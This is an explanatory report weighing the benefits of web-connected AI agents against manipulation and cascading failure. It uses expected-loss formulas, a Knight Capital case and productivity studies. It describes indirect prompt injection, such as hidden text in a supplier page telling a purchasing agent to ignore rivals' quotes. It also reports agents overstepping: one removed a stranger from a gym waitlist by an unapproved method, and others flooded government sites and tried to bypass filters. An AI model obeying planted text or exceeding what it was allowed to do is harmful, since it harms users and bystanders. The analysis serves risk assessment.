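# Weighing the Benefits of Internet-Connected AI Agents Against Manipulation and Cascading Failure

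## Internet-connected agents and the terms of a cost-benefit evaluation

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code shell. Many agents now read the open internet and act on what they find, which lets them do research, shopping and office work that used to take a person hours. The same access exposes them to false information and to text that strangers have planted for them, and a failure in one agent can affect people who never agreed to its use. Cost-benefit evaluation is a standard method for deciding whether such gains are worth such losses. The analyst lists the effects of a decision, assigns each a value and a probability, and compares the total with what would have happened otherwise. Governments have used the method for decades on roads, dams and pollution rules. The first to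 need such an evaluation for an agent is its deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work and gives it access to accounts and data.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), an AI model that takes in text and, on its own, can only produce more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software around the model, called the harness, which converts the model's output into actions and the results of those actions back into input. The user states a goal, and the model produces a plan and a first action, such as a search query. The harness runs the query and returns the results to the model, which uses them to produce the next action. The cycle repeats until the task ends or the harness stops for a person's approval. Each result becomes part of the input for what follows,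 so an error early in a long task can distort every later step.

An agent's tools determine what it can change in the world. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted about 177,000 public agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which make changes such as editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein estimated use from downloads, and 90% of downloads were for software development, so the trend mostly describes programmers' agents. Tools for financial transactions are a smaller but fast-growing group.

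An agent that reads only its deployer's files gets its information from people the deployer knows, but on the open internet anyone can write what the agent reads. An LLM receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page in a single stream of natural language, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many LLM applications have no reliable mechanism for keeping the two apart. An attacker can exploit this with indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a page, email or file to redirect the agent reading it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. It describes a typical case in which an agent working on a user's legitimate task consults an outside source that contains the injected instructions. The attacker does not need access to the user's computer, only some control over text that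 the agent will read.

The damage the planted text can do depends on the agent's action tools. Stein points out that access to the open web raises the chance that an agent encounters malicious instructions, while tools for sending email or cryptocurrency determine whether it can carry them out. A hijacked agent that can only search may mislead its user, but one with a payment tool can send money that can't be recovered.

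### How widely agents are deployed

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because they count different things. PYMNTS, a trade publisher, found in November 2026 that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI. Yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses of all sizes used some form of AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compares an estimate of 18% with one of 78% from a different survey. The gap is partly because the higher figure weights each firm by its number of employees, so large firms dominate it.

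Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups, and their account of mid-2026 is consistent with the more cautious of these figures. Firms mostly run agents internally, where staff or software can check the output, or give them narrow customer-facing jobs such as answering queries from a handbook. Consumers don't need approval from a compliance department, and some already use agents with much broader scope.

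Consumer agents moved quickly into payments in 2026. In June Visa embedded its network in ChatGPT, which lets the chatbot complete purchases at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September, passed 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). The sums are still tiny. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put agents' purchases through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, at about $20 million over the busiest shopping week of the year. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. Link captures only part of the market, but an estimate by the consultancy Bain, reported in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), is also low, at 0.4%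 of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% by value. Far larger figures, such as the $75.8 billion of Cyber Week sales in Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, cover every sale that AI influenced, including purchases people made themselves.

Official security advice supports much narrower use of agents than the products allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is unclear whether buying Christmas presents with a stored credit card qualifies.

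### One purchase from start to finish

A November 2026 test illustrates the possible gains and losses. In Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), journalists gave Muse $200 to buy gifts for five fictional relatives, with delivery by 23 November.

Both the benefit and the mistakes begin as soon as the user has stated the goal, because the agent then takes over comparing shops and prices. Muse set a $60 limit for athletic shoes to protect the overall budget and then suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas also sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. A user who knew nothing about shoe prices would not have noticed the error. Muse offered the other two brands only after the tester raised the limit, and it bought a pair of Nikes for $68.

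During the research stage, the agent reads pages written by other people, who can use them to manipulate it. Reuters reported no manipulation, but a seller could hide a line in a product description that tells shopping agents to rank the item first or, worse, to pass the user's address to another site. The reading can also burden third parties. Antena 3's *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* reports findings by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, about agents that were looking for school statistics on a US Department of Education website in June. The agents sent more than 200,000 requests, including a failed attempt to get around the site's filters with deliberately faulty data. The department noticed no effect on its services, so the burden was probably small, but the department had not deployed the agents.

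Muse asked for approval before each purchase, which gives the user a chance to catch a mistake but takes some of their attention. Some shops add their own limits. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). The cap limits the loss if the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked.

The agent can do lasting harm once it reaches the checkout. Muse got stuck 11 times while finalising purchases. After three failed attempts to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, it completed a purchase at Sephora instead. Amazon, which has blocked Muse from its site, said that the agent appears to capture and store customers' credentials; Meta declined to comment on the specific assertions. If Amazon is right, a successful attack could do a user much more harm than one unwanted order. Muse eventually bought five gifts within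 the budget. Two arrived on time, two came a day late, and the fifth had not arrived when Reuters published its report a week after the deadline.

None of this hurt a bystander, but an agent doing an equally ordinary errand can. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that a user had set to book gym classes. The agent reserved classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse. It completed the task using a method the user had never approved.

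### The terms of the evaluation

An agent's benefits and losses should be measured against a baseline of what would happen without it. People who do their own shopping in late November also get late parcels, so the three gifts that missed the deadline count against Muse only to the extent that a human shopper would have done better. The baseline can also be not doing the work at all. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider dropping low-value processes altogether, and if a firm could stop producing a report that nobody reads, an agent that writes it cheaply saves nothing. Working without agents also carries risks. JJ Milner, who has an interest in the answer because his company sells AI services, argues in ITWeb that a firm that excludes agents still has all its other cyber risks.

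Because the outcome of a task is uncertain, the evaluation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a Visa test reported by iProUP, 22 agents made 15 purchases each of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. If, hypothetically, a suitable purchase saves $20 worth of time and an unsuitable one costs $15 in returns and annoyance, the expected value is 0.57 × $20 − 0.43 × $15, or $4.95 per purchase. If an unsuitable purchase costs $30 instead, the same agent loses an average of $1.50 per purchase. Whether an agent is worth using therefore depends on the value of its successes and the cost of its failures, as well as its success rate.

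A cost-benefit evaluation needs every effect in one unit, usually money. The EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, measures gains and losses by what people would pay for a change or accept as compensation for it. This method can put a price on an hour free of Christmas shopping or a place on a gym's waiting list, but leaked medical records are much harder to value. The EPA concedes that analysts cannot value every change in practice, and effects without a price may end up counted as zero. The British government's revised appraisal rules are meant to prevent this. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, decision makers should consider non-monetised impacts, uncertainty and the distribution of gains and losses alongside the monetised total.

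Costs and benefits that arrive in different years must also be discounted to their present value so they can be compared. The method in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* is to multiply each year's costs and benefits by a factor for that year. At an illustrative rate of 4%, $1,000 saved three years from now is worth about $889 today. Discounting matters for a company that pays to connect an agent to its systems this year and expects the savings later. It also makes harms that take years to appear look smaller.

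A cost-benefit evaluation also depends on whose costs it counts. Private cost falls on the decision maker, while social cost is the total borne by everyone. Social cost includes externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the deployment, such as the gym customer who lost a place. Contracts can also shift costs among the parties. Digiday reports that the retailer Target changed its terms so that purchases an agent makes for a shopper count as authorised by the shopper. The shopper therefore bears the cost of a mistaken $300 order. This lowers Target's private cost but does not change the social cost, unless shoppers respond by supervising their agents more closely.

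All of this assumes that someone can supply the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. An agent buying the wrong laptop is a risk in Knight's sense, because anyone can run several hundred purchases and count the errors. One faulty model update disabling thousands of companies' agents at once is closer to pure uncertainty. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents rely on just three families of models, so the mechanism is plausible, but in March 2026 Stein still described such structural risks as mostly theoretical. Manipulation falls between the two. Testers can measure how often an attack succeeds, but attackers choose when to act and change their methods once a defence works, so past success rates are an unreliable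 guide. Outsiders also have little information to work with, as the index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

### Who makes the evaluation

Deployers, insurers and governments all have reason to weigh these costs and benefits, but they can agree on every probability and still get different answers. In a hypothetical case, a small firm's purchasing agent reads a planted message, pays a fraudster $10,000 and sends them a file of customers' addresses. The firm's insurance covers the stolen money above the first $2,000, so the firm loses $2,000 of it and the insurer loses $8,000.

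The firm counts the $2,000, the staff time spent dealing with the problem, and any business it loses. Milner says his clients do this by entering the impact and likelihood of each danger in a risk register and weighing it against the business's other risks. Harm to customers counts in that register only to the extent that they can sue or take their money elsewhere. The firm weighs these losses against all the labour the agent saves.

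The insurer counts the other $8,000. It receives a premium but none of the saved labour. It also has reason to care whether the same planted message works on a hundred of its other clients in the same week, which a single deployer can ignore. The insurer does not count losses that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit.

A government has reason to include what both leave out, starting with the harm to customers whose addresses a criminal now has. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British manual for appraising public decisions, defines social value as all the benefits, costs and riss that affect people's wellbeing, across the whole population and not just the government's own interests. That population is limited to residents of the United Kingdom. Transluce also traced 899 agent requests to the website of Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attack code that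 probed the site for weaknesses. If a British deployer's agents had sent those requests, a strict reading of the Treasury's definition would exclude the archive's costs.

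## The expected-loss equation and the condition for deploying

An agent that fails does not always do harm. Someone may notice the wrong order before it goes out, or the mistake may be trivial. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, allow for this in a formula for the expected loss from one decision by an automated system:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

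P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system runs at automation level A, and E[S|H] is the average severity of the loss when harm occurs. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its tasks, 10% of those failures do harm, and the average harm costs $1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $1,000, or $2 per task.

Separating the factors is useful because different people control them. The model's developer most influences how often it fails, while the deployer decides whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. Halving either factor halves the expected loss. Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations spend too much on accuracy and too little on oversight, which is plausible, though they offer no data on spending.

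### Deriving the equation

The derivation starts by splitting the expected loss into cases with and without harm:

E[Loss] = E[Loss|H] × P(H) + E[Loss|no H] × P(no H)

A decision that does no harm costs nothing, so the second half of the sum is zero, and E[Loss|H] is just the average severity, E[S|H]. The probability of harm splits in the same way, into harm after a failure and harm without one:

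P(H) = P(H|F,A) × P(F|A) + P(H|no F,A) × P(no F|A)

Srivastava and Sah then assume that harm requires a failure, which makes the second half of this sum zero too. They also assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, so P(F|A) is the same as P(F). That leaves P(H) = P(F) × P(H|F,A), and multiplying by the average severity gives the equation.

The automation level, A, runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, which measure the system's authority to decide, the difficulty of overriding it and the time people take to detect its failures. On authority, a system scores 1 if it acts alone, 0.5 if a person must approve its actions and 0 if a person makes the decision. Srivastava and Sah use the highest score because one weak point can be enough to allow harm. But this means an agent acting without approval always has A = 1, however easy it is to override.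 Users do trade one kind of control for another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%, but interruptions don't lower A for an agent that runs without approvals.

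P(H|F,A) is hard to observe directly. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the probability that a failed output is carried out, provided that every failed output that is carried out does harm. A deployer could estimate this probability by planting errors and counting how many get past the reviewers. But the assumption is a strong one, since an agent that orders blue envelopes instead of white ones may harm nobody. The share of failures carried out is therefore an upper limit on the share that do harm.

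### The best level of automation

More automation saves labour but lets more failures through. Srivastava and Sah combine the two effects in a total cost per decision:

TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

C_auto is the direct cost of running the system and C_oversight is the cost of human supervision. Both fall as automation rises. At the cheapest level, which they write as A*, a small further increase in automation leaves the total unchanged:

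dC_auto/dA + dC_oversight/dA + P(F) × E[S|H] × dP(H|F,A)/dA = 0

Economists call this a first-order condition. The first two terms are the savings from slightly more automation, and the last is the expected loss it adds. A deployer should therefore keep removing supervision until the next reduction would add as much in expected losses as it saves. If failures become more common or more expensive, A* falls.

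The condition identifies the level of automation with the lowest expected loss only if the savings shrink as automation rises and the probability of harm does not level off. Even then, the best choice may be no automation or full automation, where the condition need not hold. The condition is also hard to apply in practice because authority jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, which leaves no slope to calculate.

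In practice a deployer compares a few arrangements, as Srivastava and Sah do in a stylised example about a lender. The lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little supervision, 85% of failures do harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human review lowers the share to 15% and the loss to $225,000, saving $1,050,000 for a cost of $100,000. If a harmful failure cost $1,000 instead, the same review would save only $21,000, less than it costs, so the lender should drop it.

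A* is the cheapest way to run a system, but it may still not be worth running. Srivastava and Sah's total cost contains no term for what the work is worth, so it suits a lender that will process the applications in any case. For an agent whose work is optional, the deployer needs one more calculation:

Net benefit = value of the work − running costs − oversight costs − expected losses

The deployer should go ahead if the agent's net benefit, measured against the baseline, is positive at the best available level of automation. If several projects compete for the same money or staff, the agent also has to be a better use of those resources than the alternatives.

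### When failure depends on automation

Srivastava and Sah defend their assumption about the failure rate on the grounds that one team often builds and tests a model before another decides how to deploy it. They concede that it can break down, for instance if highly automated systems get more testing. In usage data, however, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks also fail more often, which seems likely, agents get less supervision on the tasks where they fail more.

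When a deployer removes the step where a person approves each payment, each failure becomes more likely to do harm. Failures may also become more frequent, because attackers have more reason to target the agent. Someone who plants instructions on a web page gains little by hijacking an agent that must ask before every payment, and has good reason to look for one with a stored credit card and no approval step.

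*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes a related objection to a very similar formula. Analysts had been estimating terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences, much as they would for an earthquake. But terrorists can do research before they choose a target. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an attack on one port has a 60% chance of success and an attack on another has a 30% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the better odds would defend only the first port. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the first port will work, and switches to the second in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only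 the first port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending both saves 576,000. People who attack AI agents can often do such research easily, by trying out planted text on their own copy of the same product.

If the failure rate and the severity change with automation, the first-order condition needs two more terms. Write p for the failure rate, q for the probability that a failure does harm and s for the average severity. A small increase in automation then changes the expected loss by

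p′qs + pq′s + pqs′

where a prime marks how fast a factor changes with A. Srivastava and Sah's condition contains only the middle term. When all three factors rise with automation, it understates the added loss and recommends too much automation. They accept part of this point themselves, since they expect an agent's failures to compound over several actions before anyone notices, which raises the severity.

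The factors can also rise together during an attack, and an analyst who estimates each one separately will miss this. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated 500,000 customer sessions with an agent, 3% of which came under attack. An attack raised the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the chance of catching and repairing the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the agent's reach by 2.5. Multiplying the averages of the factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real agents, but multiplying averages will underestimate the loss whenever the factors rise and fall together.

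Srivastava and Sah's equation can avoid this error because its second and third factors are conditional. The analyst has to measure how often actual failures lead to harm and how severe the actual harms are, including those from attacks, and a laboratory test of ordinary mistakes doesn't provide either number.

### Harm without a failure

The assumption that harm requires a failure is also doubtful. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes accidents, such as the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component worked as specified and the damage came from how the components interacted. Agents can cause harm like this too. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list got its user into the classes, so a test of task completion would record a success.

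An analyst can keep the assumption by counting every harmful action as a failure, whether or not the agent completed its task. But P(F) is then no longer the error rate developers measure, and someone has to check seemingly successful tasks for harm.

### What Knight Capital's loss can and cannot show

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their equation with Knight Capital, a US brokerage that lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm's trading software was conventional code rather than an AI agent, but it acted faster than its operators could follow.

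Human intervention does not always lower the probability or the size of a harm. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last. The old code on that server no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. While handling 212 customer orders, the firm made more than 4 million trades. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction as well.

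Knight Capital (2012) announced the $440 million figure the next day. The firm's quarterly results later put the damage at $461.1 million, including related costs. Srivastava and Sah set the earlier figure equal to the expected loss. They use 0.9 as the probability that a failure does harm and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million as the severity:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

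They conclude that P(F) was about 0.98 for each software deployment, or near-certain failure.

This does not follow. An expected loss is an average over all deployments, including the many that cause no trouble, while $440 million is what one bad deployment cost. If only one deployment in 1,000 fails, Srivastava and Sah's other numbers give an expected loss of $450,000 per deployment, and the bad one can still cost $440 million. To estimate the failure rate, an analyst would need to know how many similar deployments Knight had made and how many had failed. Srivastava and Sah call for such data in their plans for later research, but they do not have it for Knight. Their 0.98 would also mean that the firm risked ruin almost every time it updated its software, which is hard to reconcile with its survival until 2012.

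The other two inputs are also weak. The 0.9 is Srivastava and Sah's score for Knight's automation level, which they reuse as a probability. In their lender example, the same automation level gives a probability of 0.85. By their own scoring rule, a system that trades without approval should score 1 for automation. The other input is the maximum exposure rather than an average severity. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier trading error in October 2011, so its harmful failures varied greatly in size.

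Some of the analysis still holds. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better oversight would have lowered the probability of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15 and the expected loss by 83%. That percentage is the same for any failure rate, because the failure rate cancels out. But the 0.15 is an assumption, and the proposed oversight includes a switch that halts trading within five minutes, which would mainly have reduced the severity of the harm rather than its probability. If the losses built up evenly over the 45 minutes, stopping after five would have limited Knight's loss to about $49 million. Srivastava and Sah also estimate that better testing could have cut the expected loss by 90%, but this figure depends entirely on the unsupported 0.98. The SEC suggested that a written procedure for double-checking the deployment, which would have been much cheaper than either measure, could have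 caught the missed server.

### Authority and propagation

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a different formula for the harm from an autonomous system:

Expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is the value at risk, and action authority is what the system may change without a person involved. Propagation is the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. In one example of why propagation matters, a purchasing agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the firm overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would have stopped the agent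 after roughly ten orders and saved about three-quarters of that.

This formula makes explicit what the agent may do and how long it may go unchecked, both of which a deployer can change without improving the model. Srivastava and Sah's equation leaves them implicit in the probability and severity of harm. Their equation can still handle the forty orders, but the analyst has to decide whether these are forty small harms or one large one. Treating them as forty independent mistakes would be wrong, because a single page caused them all.

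Darapaneni and colleagues call their formula conceptual, and it is harder to use for calculation, so it is most useful as a checklist. Authority has no clear unit. The factors also overlap. A shopper who caps an agent's spending at $200 limits both its authority and the value at risk, so multiplying the two would count the cap twice.

They also offer their own version of the best level of automation. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. The average cost per action is

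T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Setting the slope to zero gives a* = (c − h)/(2βh). With β = 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review if h is 0.3 times the cost of a review, but only 8% if h is 0.8 times that cost. Once h exceeds the review cost, a person should check everything. Darapaneni and colleagues say that full autonomy never pays when errors spread, but their formula does not support this. With the same β, if h is less than a quarter of the review cost, a* comes out above 1 and full autonomy is cheapest. The model also takes it for granted that reviewers catch every harmful action. Nobody has estimated h or β in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge.

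### A worked example

A complete evaluation needs a value for the work as well as the losses. The following example is invented, and none of its numbers describes a real agent. The agent does 100,000 tasks a year, each worth $6 after running costs, for a total of $600,000. As in the calculation at the start, 2% of tasks fail, 10% of the failures do harm and the average harm is $1,000, so mistakes cost $200,000. Human review costs $50,000. In addition, 100 of the tasks meet an attack, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $20,000, which adds $40,000. The net benefit is

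$600,000 − $200,000 − $50,000 − $40,000 = $310,000

Attacks have their own line because an average based on ordinary mistakes would leave out the losses they cause. In a year, the agent makes 2,000 ordinary mistakes and suffers two successful attacks. The attacks add 0.1% to the number of failures but 20% to the losses.

The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the value of that input at which the net benefit falls to zero.

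| Input | Starting value | Net benefit if halved | Net benefit if doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per task | $6 | $10,000 | $910,000 | $2.90 |
| Number of tasks | 100,000 | $110,000 | $710,000 | 22,500 |
| Failure rate | 2% | $410,000 | $110,000 | 5.1% |
| Share of failures that do harm | 10% | $410,000 | $110,000 | 25.5% |
| Average harm | $1,000 | $410,000 | $110,000 | $2,550 |
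| Cost of review | $50,000 | $335,000 | $260,000 | $360,000 |
| Tasks that meet an attack | 100 | $330,000 | $270,000 | 875 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | $330,000 | $270,000 | 17.5% |
| Loss per successful attack | $20,000 | $330,000 | $270,000 | $175,000 |

The value per task affects the net benefit most. If the agent saves $3 per task instead of $6, nearly all of the net benefit disappears. A deployer who measures the error rate carefully but guesses at the time saved can therefore still get the net benefit badly wrong. The number of tasks has the next largest effect, followed by the three inputs for ordinary mistakes, which have equal effects because the equation multiplies them together. The cost of review and the three inputs for attacks matter much less, at least when they change one at a time.

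The table understates the importance of review because it holds the share of harmful failures at 10%, and review helps keep that share low. Suppose 30% of failures would do harm without review. Dropping review would save $50,000 but raise the cost of mistakes to $600,000, and the agent would lose $40,000 a year. Now suppose spending $100,000 on review lowers the share to 6% and spending $200,000 lowers it to 5%. The net benefit would be $340,000 in the first case and $260,000 in the second. Of these four review budgets, $100,000 gives the highest net benefit. Srivastava and Sah's first-order condition describes the same search in smaller steps.

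Attacks can also matter far more than the table suggests, because doubling is a reasonable test for a stable error rate but a mild one when attackers are trying to improve. If attackers found a method that worked half the time, attacks would cost $1 million a year and the net benefit would fall to −$650,000. The number of attacked tasks and the success rate are also likely to rise together, since attackers will use a method more if it works. If both tripled, attacks would cost $360,000 and the net benefit would fall to −$10,000. The example also leaves out insurance premiums and rare disasters, and a single extra loss of $310,000 would wipe out the year's gain.

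## Measuring what an agent is worth

The net benefit in the worked example depended most on the value of each task, which the example simply set at $6. A real deployer has to estimate that value, usually from what the work would cost without the agent. Suppose an employee takes two hours to write a market report, at $60 an hour. An agent can write one for $5 in running costs, but someone has to check it, and the employee rewrites any report that fails the check. Call the employee's cost H, the share of reports that pass s, the running cost r and the cost of checking one report c. A report costs H without the agent and r + c + (1 − s)H with it, so the saving per report is

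Saving = sH − r − c

If 80% of the reports pass, the saving is $91 minus the cost of the check. The employee's time costs a dollar a minute, so a ten-minute skim reduces the saving to $81. But if the report cites 30 web pages and the checker needs three minutes for each, the check costs $90 and the agent saves $1. With that $90 check, a free agent would still save only $6, and an agent at the current price whose reports passed 95% of the time would save $19.

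If the checker read only one report in ten, the average cost of checking would fall to $9. But 18% of the reports would then go out with undetected faults, and any harm from those faults should count as a loss. Programmers can check much of an agent's code with automated tests at almost no cost. An analyst who deducts the cost of checking from the benefit and also includes it in the oversight costs will count it twice.

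The employee is not always the right comparison. If ordinary software can produce an equally good report for $20, then H is $20, and with a ten-minute check the agent saves $1. If nobody would otherwise write the report, H is what it is worth to its readers. If that is $15, the agent loses $3 per report.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most tests of agents measure only s, the share of work that passes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures it on 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the index. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was $633. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and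 decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

In October 2025, Manus scored highest of six agents, passing 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, the model Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at its high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for other models.

These percentages count projects, which differ greatly in price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded on cheaper ones. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, but Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 and Grok 4 only $858. If Fable 5.2's successes were as skewed towards cheap projects as Manus's, it would earn about 20% of the money. The skew probably shrinks as agents improve, since an agent that completed every project would earn all the money.

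The earnings figure also leaves out the cost of running the agent and checking its work. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a client would have to check an average of 40 projects to find one worth accepting, which would take 7.6 hours. At 41.3%, it would take about 28 minutes. This improvement is therefore worth more than the extra completed projects alone. Clients would probably take longer than the evaluators, who had a professional's finished version to compare with the agent's.

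Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much agents could reduce the cost of the whole set of projects, a measure they call autoflation. It uses the cost of the cheapest successful method for each project, human or AI. This assumes that the client knows in advance where the agent will succeed, because the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of discovering that they failed. Nearly 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files, which a client would notice on opening them, but the 46% with poor quality would take longer to judge.

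The index also excludes work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to replace a freelancer who has to clarify the brief with the client.

Another measure compares an agent's cost with a person's. The research organisation METR calls it the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent or a person would produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise, so a buyer who didn't check the results would have paid for no real improvement.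 The newest models at the end of 2026 are stronger than these six, so their horizons are probably higher.

### Productivity in real workplaces

A field experiment can measure how an agent changes the work of the people around it, which a benchmark can't. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran on its own customer service in August 2024. One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba. The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an agent that answered standard queries, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Across 680,676 chats, the agent shortened the average chat by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds, without a significant change in customers' ratings. Workers handle about three chats at once, so the labour saved per chat was probably closer to five seconds.

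The average combines very different results. Chats the agent was able to take became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The agent finished 35% of its chats without human help, in about a third the time a person would have needed. When a worker had to take over, the chat usually lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start. It took 19% longer if the query was beyond the agent's abilities, and 41% longer if the customer was already frustrated.

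The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent gave the workers more time to concentrate. The effects are small, but these chats made up 94% of the total. If both types of chat were about equally long, almost two-thirds of the time saved came from chats that the agent took no part in. An evaluation of the agent's own chats alone would have missed most of the benefit and found mainly unhappy customers.

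Evidence from programming is harder to interpret. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which METR paid 57 developers $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. With AI, the ten developers from the first study took 18% less time and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

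Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

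Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding tasks back. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the result estimates the value of upgrading to a newer model, not the value of using AI at all.

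Faster individual work does not always lead to more finished products. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which records software teams' work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies wrote 30% more lines of code after introducing agents, but the rate at which they completed tasks and product features did not change significantly. The time between submitting code and merging it into the product rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The companies did not adopt agents at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it is consistent with the market report's calculation, in which checking took up nearly all of the saving.

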